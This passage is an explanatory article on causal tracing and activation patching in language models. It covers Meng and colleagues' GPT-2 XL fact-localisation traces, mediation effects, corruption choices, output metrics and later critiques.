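# Causal tracing: finding which internal states of a language model determine its output

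## What an intervention on a forward pass measures

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model determine its output. A researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", damages the input until "Seattle" is no longer the likely continuation, and then restores internal states from the undamaged run one at a time to see which of them bring the answer back. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find where GPT models recall facts. Causal tracing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation inside neural networks as well as their outputs. Several related methods also replace something inside the network and measure the effect on the output.

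### The grid of hidden states

Most current language models, including GPT models, are decoder-only transformers. Such a model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to those probabilities. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed during the pass.

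The pass begins by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. The attention layer adds information from that position and earlier ones; it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions to draw on. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Write h(i, l) for the hidden state, meaning the vector at position i after layer l. The update in Meng and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, is

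h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a(i, l) is the attention contribution, which depends on the states of layer l−1 at positions 1 to i. The MLP contribution m(i, l) depends only on the sum h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) at position i. After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to one, which gives the probabilities.

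The states form a grid of token positions by layers, with 480 cells for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. In the equation, only attention carries information from one position to another, and only to later positions. The last position starts out as little more than the embedding of "downtown", so any information about the Space Needle in the prediction must have reached that position through attention at some layer.

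Layers also add and never overwrite. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream: the hidden state after layer l equals the embedding plus every attention and MLP output up to that point, and what one layer has written stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Newer models, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note, also tend to bring in word order inside attention and not at the embedding. The grid is the same either way.)

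### Information that is present and information that is used

One way to study a hidden state is to train a probe, usually a small linear classifier, to predict some property from it, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. If the probe does well on new sentences, the state contains that information, but it doesn't follow that any later layer uses it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features that align with a probe can differ from those that affect a model's output. They used a truth probe for Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, in a setting where the prompt tells the model to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into thousands of separate features, they ranked the same features once by how closely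 they align with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to them. Twelve features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing features in both top hundreds flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number from the probe's top hundred alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features did have a large effect on the probe's own reading. The probe's direction as a whole does influence the model's answers in this setting, so a bad probe doesn't explain the result.

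A probe can also miss a state that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, replacing some middle-layer states flips the prediction, although a probe recovers little from them. It also reports that a probe reads the count accurately from some final-layer states, although replacing them changes nothing. An intervention would show that a middle-layer state matters, but not whether it carries the count itself or an intermediate signal used to compute it.

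### Total and indirect effects

The usual framework for testing use is causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics. It separates the effect of a treatment on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is the mediator, and the analysis estimates how much of the change in the patients' health came through it and how much came directly from the drug.

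In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To check whether training is responsible, they also ran a GPT-2 small with random weights. Its average total effect over a set of such profession prompts was 0.12, compared with 112.3 in the trained model.

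To measure a mediator's role, researchers combine the two runs. For the direct effect, they change the prompt to "man" but keep the chosen neuron at the value it had under "nurse". For the indirect effect, they keep the prompt at "nurse" and give only the neuron the value it would have had under "man". Any change in the ratio in this second case comes from that neuron and its downstream effects. A doctor can't run this experiment on a single patient, who either took the drug or didn't, so statisticians have to estimate the missing outcome from other people. With a model, researchers can measure every outcome because they can run the same sentence as often as they like, under any intervention.

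In a longer version of the study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig and colleagues looked at how effects combine. On sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3% in any GPT-2 model. The heads' direct and indirect effects also roughly summed to the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a non-linear model.

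Replacing all neurons at once at the profession word reproduces the total effect, 112.3 in GPT-2 small, but the effects of single neurons summed to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues interpret this gap as synergy. Some of it may be arithmetic, because changes in the ratio multiply rather than add. Two neurons that each double the ratio have individual effects of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3.

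Meng and colleagues measure effects as differences in probability. Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, which uses the intact prompt, and 0.10 in the corrupted run, where the words "Space Needle" are damaged. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A third run repeats the corrupted run but restores the hidden state from the clean run at one position and one layer, then lets the rest of the pass continue from there. "Seattle" now has a probability of 0.45, so the indirect effect of that state is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, half of the total effect. Averaging the indirect effect over many prompts gives the average indirect effect, or AIE.

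The indirect effects of hidden states can overlap, so if restoring one state recovers half of the total effect, the other states are not limited to the remaining half. The state one layer up at the same position is the same vector plus two additions, and restoring it instead might well recover 0.36. Restoring a third state might recover 0.34. A row of neighbouring cells with high values may therefore be one signal passing up through the layers.

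### Patching in two directions

Activation patching is the general method of replacing an internal activation in one run with the activation from another. The Seattle example puts a clean state into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Denoising tests whether the clean state is sufficient to restore the answer when everything else starts from the corrupted input. Noising puts a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the clean state it replaces is necessary for the answer. The two results can differ, because a component with a working backup can appear sufficient under denoising but unnecessary under noising.

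The second run determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" differ in the landmark and little else, so patching with them finds the components that deal with the landmark. Patching with activations from the Italian version of the original sentence would find components that track the language. Neither experiment would single out components that only register that the answer should be a place, since all three prompts call for a place. The Louvre prompt is a counterfactual prompt, which is a natural prompt that differs from the original in one respect and has another correct answer.

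Knockout, or ablation, doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average over a dataset, or blocks attention between two positions, and observes how the model's output changes. This test is cruder because it removes everything the component contributed, including information about the language and grammar as well as the landmark. It can also give later layers inputs unlike any they receive on ordinary text.

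A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

Papers use the term "causal tracing" inconsistently. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives it as another name for activation patching in general, and many papers use it that way. Others use it only for the 2022 procedure, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name and then restores selected clean states. Heimersheim and Nanda would rather drop the name. Here, "causal tracing" means only the 2022 procedure, and "activation patching" covers everything broader.

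### What to measure at the output

A patch changes the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, and researchers have to summarize these changes as a single number. Zhang and Nanda compare three ways to do this.

In the Seattle example, the quantity measured is the probability of the correct answer. The effect of a patch is this probability in the patched run minus the same probability in the corrupted run.

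Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as "Seattle" minus "Paris". Zhang and Nanda divide the increase in logit difference from the patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares entire distributions. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the token's probability in the clean run times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the token's probability in the other run. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The effect of a patch is how much it reduces the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run.

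The Seattle numbers can go through all three, if one pretends that "Seattle" and "Paris" share all the probability between them:

| Measure | Clean run | Corrupted run | Patched run | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Seattle" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Logit difference, "Seattle" minus "Paris" | 1.39 | −2.20 | −0.20 | 56% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.36 | 0.26 | 81% |

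Heimersheim and Nanda point out that probability depends exponentially on the logits, so a patch that changes a logit by the same amount each time can change the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the logits before the patch.

### Three questions about one fact

Suppose restoring the hidden state after layer 15, at the end of "Space Needle", brings back the output "Seattle". This doesn't establish that the model stores the fact in layer 15, or that layer 15 is the place to change it. Which state restores the output, where the fact is stored, and where to edit it are three questions that may have different answers.

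Which state carries the information in this run? This is what the intervention tests, for this prompt, this corruption and this output measure.

Restoring the state after layer 15 does not show which weights produced the information in it. That state is the sum of the embedding, fifteen attention outputs and fifteen MLP outputs. Restoring it restores every term, and the decisive one could have come from layer 3. Patching a single MLP output narrows down the source somewhat, but that output also depends on what the lower layers computed.

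Finding out which weights are best to change to make the model say "Paris" requires actually editing them. Later layers add to the same running sum, so a large enough addition there can outweigh what is already in the sum, wherever it came from. An edit also has to hold when someone rephrases the prompt and leave other facts unchanged, and a trace measures neither.

Meng and colleagues open their paper with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" They used causal traces to form a hypothesis about storage in the MLP layers, then tested it by rewriting weights.

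## Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Most of the causal traces in the 2022 paper come from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Arora (2023) reran the paper's Space Needle example in a public notebook, *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, which prints the model's predictions at each stage. The tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "The Space Needle is in downtown" has seven tokens. The subject takes up the first four, so the last subject token is "le". GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the grid of tokens and layers has 336 cells.

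### The three runs

The clean run is an ordinary forward pass during which the researcher saves every hidden state. In Arora's notebook, GPT-2 XL gives "Seattle" a probability of 97.6%. The second most likely token, at 0.3%, is "Bellev", the start of Bellevue, a nearby city.

The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens before they enter the first layer. If h(i, 0) is the embedding at position i, the corrupted version is

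h\*(i, 0) = h(i, 0) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, ν²) and ν = 3σ

Each coordinate of ε is a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, σ, is about 0.045 in GPT-2 XL, which makes ν about 0.135. The noise vector is therefore roughly three times as long as a typical embedding. The original embedding is still part of the sum, but the model can no longer use much of it.

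In Arora's run, one draw of noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" to 2.6%, putting it third behind "Los" (3.3%) and "San" (3.2%) and just ahead of "Toronto" and "Chicago". The ten most likely tokens were all North American cities or the beginnings of their names. The noise left the words "is in downtown" intact, so the model still predicted a city and lost only the information about which one. A trace that uses this corruption can therefore find states that carry information about the landmark, but not the states that make the model expect a city.

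Some noise samples do more damage than others, so Meng and colleagues repeat the process with ten samples for each prompt and average the results.

The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings and restores one saved clean state. If the restored state is at "le" after layer 15, layer 16 receives a clean vector at that position, and later positions can attend to it. The states at "Space" and "Need" stay corrupted, and the upper layers at "le" still attend to them.

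Write P[o] for the probability of the correct answer o in the clean run, P\*[o] for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(i, l)[o] for its probability after restoring the state at position i and layer l. The effects are then

TE = P[o] − P\*[o]

IE(i, l) = P\*(i, l)[o] − P\*[o]

AIE(i, l) = the mean of IE(i, l) over all prompts

For Arora's single noise draw, the total effect is 0.976 − 0.026 = 0.950. A complete map of the hidden states takes 336 restored runs, one for each cell. Arora also maps the MLP and attention outputs. According to the notebook, all three maps together take under a minute on an ordinary graphics card.

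The architecture determines the effect of restoring some cells. Restoring the top state at "downtown" brings back the full 97.6%, because the model computes its output from that vector alone. Restoring the embedding of "is" changes nothing, because no noise was added to it. Two groups of cells have large effects. The late site is at "downtown" in the upper layers, and Meng and colleagues call it "unsurprising". The information has to reach the last position before the model can use it. They describe the early site, at "le" in the middle layers, as a new discovery.

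The token "le" on its own is a word fragment unrelated to Seattle, but in a model that reads from left to right, it is the first position where the whole name is available. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on editing many facts at once, proposes that attention in the early layers gathers the parts of the name at this position. The state there could then represent the Space Needle by the middle layers.

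### Averages over a thousand facts

For the averages, Meng and colleagues collected facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. They took prompts from CounterFact, their dataset of simple statements about people, places and products, and had the model continue each one with its most likely token at every step. If the correct answer appeared before any other capitalised word, they counted the fact as known and kept the text up to the answer as a tracing prompt. They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

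The correct token has an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The average total effect is 18.6 percentage points. (Subtracting the rounded averages gives 18.5.)

The 27.0% is low for facts the model predicts correctly, and far below the figure for the Space Needle. A fact qualified as long as the correct token was the most likely one, even if its probability was modest. A fact with a clean probability of 5% can hardly add more than 5 points to any cell, while the Space Needle can add 95, so the averaged map mostly reflects facts to which the model assigns a high probability. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by dividing each fact's indirect effect by its total effect.

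Prompts also differ in length, so there is no common grid to average over. Meng and colleagues group the tokens by role: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the first token after it, any further tokens, and the last token of the prompt. Each cell of the averaged map combines one role with one layer. The main results are:

| What the run restores | Where | AIE, in points | Share of total effect |
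|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

Restoring a single vector in the middle of the network, usually several tokens before the answer, recovers almost half of the probability lost to the noise. The 8.7-point gain comes from the paper's main text. The appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after this restoration, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap.

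The MLP and attention figures are not directly comparable with the figure for hidden states, because they come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once. Meng and colleagues did this because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. The ten layers run from four below the plotted layer to five above it. The 6.6 points are therefore the effect of restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 together, about a fifth of the network's MLP layers.

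Meng and colleagues infer from the negligible single-layer effects that the information accumulates over several layers. That fits a network in which each layer adds to a running sum. Measuring effects as changes in probability may also make single layers look weaker than they are. For example, if "Seattle" starts at 2.6% and each of ten MLP layers would raise its logit by 0.4 with the other logits unchanged, all ten together would raise its probability to 59%. One layer alone would raise it only to 3.8%, even though it contributes a tenth of the total logit increase.

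The window also blurs the map. If only one MLP layer mattered, every window containing it would have a large effect, and the map would show a band ten layers wide. We therefore can't tell from such a band whether one layer matters or ten layers each contribute a little.

### Severing the MLP layers

Restoring clean MLP outputs shows that they help when a researcher inserts them. It doesn't show that a restored hidden state depends on the MLP layers above it to have its effect. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while preventing the MLP layers above it from responding:

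1. They run the corrupted prompt and record the output of every MLP layer at the last subject token.
2. They run the corrupted prompt again and restore the clean hidden state at that token after layer l. In each layer above l, they insert the recorded corrupted MLP output at that token, in place of the output the layer would now compute. The attention layers run as usual, and so do the MLP layers at all other positions.
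3. They compare the indirect effect with the effect of an ordinary restoration at layer l, and repeat this for each layer.

In the severed run, the state at the last subject token after some higher layer k is

h(i, k) = clean h(i, l) + Σ a(i, j) + Σ m\*(i, j), summing over layers j from l + 1 to k

The m\* terms are the recorded MLP outputs, which stay at their corrupted values. The attention terms respond to the restored state. Clean information can still travel up the running sum and through attention to later tokens, but it can't change the MLP outputs at this position.

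For states in the lowest layers, severing the MLP layers removes most of the indirect effect. Restoring a clean state there brings back the answer only if later MLP layers can process it. For states in the higher layers, severing them makes little difference, so the vector already contains the MLP layers' contribution. Meng and colleagues place this change in the middle of the network, at around layer 18. They saw no such change when they severed the attention layers at the last subject token instead.

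The gap between the ordinary and the severed effect would have to shrink towards the top of any network, because restoring a state near the bottom leaves more than forty MLP layers to freeze, while restoring one near the top leaves only a few. The result is still informative because the gap closes in the middle of the network, with more than half of the MLP layers still above it, and because severing attention involves the same imbalance but doesn't produce the same pattern.

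More seriously, the severed run combines a clean state with MLP outputs computed from noise, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces. The recorded outputs may contain misleading information about some other subject, so part of the lost effect could come from interference, which the experiment can't separate from the loss of a necessary computation.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* repeats the test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The gap between the ordinary and severed effects is large in the lower layers and shrinks after layer 8. The paper therefore selects layers 3 to 8 as the critical range for its edits.

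### The localized factual association hypothesis

To explain these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the model stores facts in the parameters of its middle MLP layers. Such a layer receives a vector that represents the subject and produces an output containing properties the model has memorised about it. The outputs of several of these layers add up at the last subject token. Attention in the upper layers then copies the accumulated information to the last prompt token, where the model predicts the answer.

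The trace supports the choice of token most directly, because it compares all positions and the last subject token has the strongest average effect outside the late site. The evidence for the middle layers is also direct but less precise. The best hidden state is at layer 15, the best window of MLP outputs is around layer 17, and the results of the severed experiment change at around layer 18. These three measurements agree to within a few layers, but two of them depend on many MLP layers at once.

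The windowed maps and the severed experiment both support a special role for MLP layers at the early site. They show that these layers compute something the answer depends on. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that the MLP weights store the association between the Space Needle and Seattle. Comparing runs cannot test this claim because every run in the experiment uses the same weights.

Suppose, for example, that the middle MLP layers only worked out which entity the name refers to, and that attention weights in higher layers stored the link from that entity to its city. The traces would look much the same, because a clean state at "le" would still restore the answer and severing the MLP layers would still destroy the effect of the lower states. To support the view that MLP layers store facts, Meng and colleagues cite Mor Geva and colleagues (2021), who described these layers as key-value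 memories, in which an input pattern acts as a key and retrieves an associated value.

The evidence partly supports the copying step. Restoring attention outputs at the last prompt token has a large effect, which peaks around layer 32, so attention does deliver useful information there. But the intervention replaces attention's output without identifying which position the information came from. Showing that it came from the last subject token would require blocking attention from the last prompt token to that token.

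Meng and colleagues also suggest that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. They base this on an earlier finding that swapping adjacent transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. The traces provide no evidence for or against the idea.

The hypothesis covers only facts that link a subject to an object through a relation, such as which city a landmark is in or which sport a person plays. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

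### Checks on the averaged map

The same two sites appear in other GPT-style models. Meng and colleagues traced GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), GPT-J and the open model GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion). In each model, MLP outputs matter at the last subject token and attention matters at the end of the prompt. In GPT-J, attention in the first few layers also has a more visible effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J, with 28 layers, has to collect the parts of a name within a layer or two, while GPT-2 XL can use more layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early MLP site and a late attention site in four models that generate text by filling in masked positions.

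Other checks changed the corruption. One drew noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, and another drew each coordinate from a uniform distribution between −3σ and 3σ. Both did less damage than the standard noise, so the total effects were smaller, but they were still large enough to trace. These variations are fairly mild, since each still adds random numbers to the subject's embeddings. Later researchers tested the choice of corruption more severely.

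The noise covers only the subject, so the last subject token is also the last corrupted token. The early site might therefore appear there only because the corruption ends there. To rule this out, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the next token, such as "is" in the Space Needle prompt. The effects became somewhat weaker, which they attribute to the model losing part of the relation between subject and answer. The early site stayed at the last subject token, and the MLP outputs there remained important.

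An early version of the paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, includes a trace without noise. It takes hidden states from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe and inserts them, one at a time, into the same sentence about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Some of these states change the predicted sport from basketball to soccer. They lie at the same two sites, near the end of the name and near the end of the prompt. This is one pair of sentences, not an average, but it shows that a state at the early site can carry a particular answer into a run where another answer would be correct.

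Integrated gradients, applied to the same prompts, produced scattered maps in which neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers stood out. This method measures a state's importance by adding up how sensitive the output is to small changes in the state, along a path from a baseline to its actual value. Meng and colleagues present the result as a case where causal tracing finds structure that a gradient method misses. The comparison can't settle which method is right, because they measure different things. Replacing a state entirely can have a large effect on the output even when small changes to that state hardly matter. The two-site pattern is therefore a finding about replacing whole vectors, and other definitions of importance need not reproduce it.

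### Facts that don't fit the average

The last subject token isn't always the decisive one. Meng and colleagues compare two prompts about Microsoft products. For NTFS, a file system, the decisive MLP outputs are at the last letter, as in the average result. For "Windows Media Player", the model doesn't need the word "Player" to name the company. The decisive MLP outputs are at "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media".

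Similarly, when GPT-2 XL gives Tokyo as the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive states are at "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". In a prompt about where the French noblewoman Madame de Montesson died, they are at "Madame". For one of these two names, restoring a clean state at the last token lowered the probability of the correct answer.

The Windows and Mitsubishi cases suggest that the early site is where the model has read enough of the name to answer the question, which is often but not always at the end. In the Montesson case, the prompt passed the test for a known fact because the model completed it correctly, but the trace suggests that the model may have guessed a French city from the woman's French title without recalling anything about her. In another prompt, which asks what instrument a musician plays, no window of MLP outputs inside the name has a decisive effect, and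 the model seems to rely on the word "performing" to guess the piano. Averages over "known" facts include guesses of this kind.

Some figures in the appendix suggest how much individual facts vary. The 8.7 points for hidden states come from using layer 15 for all 1,000 facts. With the best layer chosen for each fact, restoring the last subject token raises the average probability to 19.5%, 11.0 points above the corrupted run. The difference is larger for MLP outputs. A window at one fixed place recovers at most 6.6 points, but choosing the best window for each fact raises the average probability to 23.6%, a gain of 15.1 points, or about four fifths of the total effect.

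Part of this difference is a statistical artefact. Taking the highest of several hundred noisy values will give a larger number than measuring any fixed cell, even if every fact has its true peak in the same place. The rest comes from facts that peak at different tokens and layers. If ten facts each had a 30-point effect at a single layer, and that layer was different for each fact, the averaged map would show 3 points at each of the ten layers. A broad band of moderate effects in the average is therefore compatible with either a sharp peak or a broad band in every fact.

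Meng and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals around their averages, and the peaks at both sites are clearly higher than the surrounding cells. The intervals show that the averages are reliable, but not how far the result for a single fact may differ from them.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recomputed the averaged map for GPT-2 XL with the original settings. The division between MLP and attention reappeared, but the MLP outputs also had an effect at the late site, though a weaker one. One of the traces Meng and colleagues published shows this pattern of MLP effects at both sites more strongly. Niu and colleagues conclude that the division of labour is less stable than Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022.

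Niu and colleagues also traced grammatical agreement, where the model has to choose between forms such as "is" and "are". In prompts that test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "those", the early MLP site and late attention site did not appear. In prompts about subject-verb agreement, the MLP outputs had their strongest effect at layers 30 to 35, after the attention peak at about layer 25, which is the reverse of the order for facts. They argue from these results against a fixed two-stage process. The results also support the 2022 paper in one way, because if adding noise and restoring states automatically produced the two-site pattern, it should have appeared for grammar too.

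The variation between facts is clearest in GPT-J, for which Hase and colleagues traced 652 known facts one at a time, usually restoring five MLP layers together. The editing methods based on the averaged trace change weights in layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), but many of the individual facts had their largest effects in other layers, including 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

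## How noise, metric and layer window change the trace

Traces of different facts peak in different layers, and the researcher's settings also affect where a trace peaks and how sharply. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's embeddings, measures the probability of the correct answer, and restores MLP outputs ten layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda varied the noise, the metric and the number of layers restored to see how traces in GPT-2 XL change.

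### Noise or another real subject

Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. From Meng and colleagues' datasets they selected 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). The prompts in a pair have different answers but the same number of tokens, so each state in one run has a counterpart in the other. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gives the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%, well above the average for the facts in the 2022 traces. Zhang and Nanda used the same prompts for the noise runs, so the choice of facts can't explain a difference between the two corruptions.

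They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect has a clear peak around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues found theirs. With another real subject, the peak hardly stands out. Across window sizes, the noise peak is two to five times as high, and the contrast appears with both probability and logit difference. (The lowest three layers have large effects too, but the first MLP layer strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task.)

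The peak in the middle layers was a main reason for thinking that MLP layers there store facts, so its near-disappearance weakens that hypothesis without refuting it. In a run on the Kinkakuji prompt, the embeddings and the unpatched layers still raise the probability of "Kyoto", and the restored MLP outputs have to overcome this effect. A noisy run may have no such opposing effect, in which case the same MLP outputs would change the prediction more.

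Replacing part of the prompt with other text sometimes produces a sharper map than adding noise. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, replacing the numbers with other numbers concentrated the effect in a few MLP layers up to four times as strongly as noise did. On multiplication problems, the two methods gave nearly the same result. They also pick out partly different sets of attention heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend using replacement text whenever some with the same number of tokens exists, though they do not claim that maps made with noise are illusory.

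The trace also depends on the strength of the noise. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the 2022 paper, the model may still give the correct answer, in which case there is nothing to restore.

### States outside normal use

The model never received embeddings this noisy during training. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the later layers can't process the resulting inputs normally, so the noise would break the model's mechanisms as well as remove information about the subject.

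They looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research on this task had identified a few attention heads, called name movers, that copy a name to the output, and other heads that steer them away from the repeated name. On 500 clean sentences, the name movers give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the correct answer becomes "John" and the name movers attend to "John" in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

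The split in attention is weak evidence on its own, because it may be a normal response to missing information about the second name. Zhang and Nanda got stronger evidence by restoring the clean outputs of the steering heads, which should direct the name movers away from the wrong name. This recovered the entire logit difference in the run with a replaced name (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 in the noisy run. The restored outputs were the same in both runs, so something else in the noisy run must interfere with the name movers. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

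Even with natural prompts, patching can produce unnatural states because it mixes two runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the origin. They also measured such shifts in practice with three common kinds of intervention.

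A shift of this kind can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's result is unchanged. In what Grant and colleagues call the pernicious case, the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and the patch may then produce the expected answer through that pathway.

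*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether researchers could notice this by planting such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt and switch on only when an intervention pushes later layers out of their usual range. A patched state's distance from natural states turned out to be a poor warning sign. On prompts about "he" and "she", patched states that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than those that succeeded genuinely, by two common distance measures.

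Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring about patches between natural prompts, though the check can miss pathways in which only the combination of neuron values is unusual. We can infer little about the 2022 traces from this result, because Liu and Chen did not test noisy embeddings.

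### Probability and logit difference

To compare probability with logit difference, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of the prompt. For each measure, they added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
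| Another real subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When the trace uses noise and measures logit difference, the middle of the subject's name has a larger total effect than its last token. The special importance of the last subject token, the best-supported finding of the 2022 traces, therefore depends partly on the measure. But these totals include the lowest layers, where MLP outputs matter on any task, so they don't establish that the middle-layer peak has moved to another token.

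Probability exaggerates sharp transitions. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 Medium. Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly but the probability jumps. A measure based on the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where "Paris" passes the last tokens ranked above it, and barely reflects the changes at other layers. Either jump may only mark the layer where a gradual change crosses a threshold, rather than the layer where the model computes the answer.

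Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. A head that lowers the answer's logit by 1 reduces the answer's probability from 50% to 27%, a loss of 23 points. If the corruption has already brought the probability down to 3%, at most 3 points can be lost, and the same head reduces it to 1.1%, a loss of less than 2 points.

Zhang and Nanda found this problem in the John and Mary sentences. GPT-2 small has two known heads that lower the logit of the correct name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's, which meant a loss of about 2.7 percentage points. When they replaced the second name, the original answer kept an average probability of only 3%, and one of the two heads, with an effect of −2.2 points, went undetected. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell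 to 0.05% and neither head was detected. Using logit difference, they detected both heads in each case. With noise, the answer kept a probability of 13%, which was high enough to detect both heads by probability too.

Logit difference also cancels the contribution of heads that raise the logits of all names equally, which are useful for the sentence but don't help to choose between John and Mary. The measure can still mislead, because it rises whenever the logit of the wrong answer falls. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit, so a patch that damages the model and makes its predictions more uniform will look like partial recovery. They advise checking the two answers separately. Noise also provides no natural wrong answer to subtract, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the other prompt in the pair.

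### One layer or a window of layers

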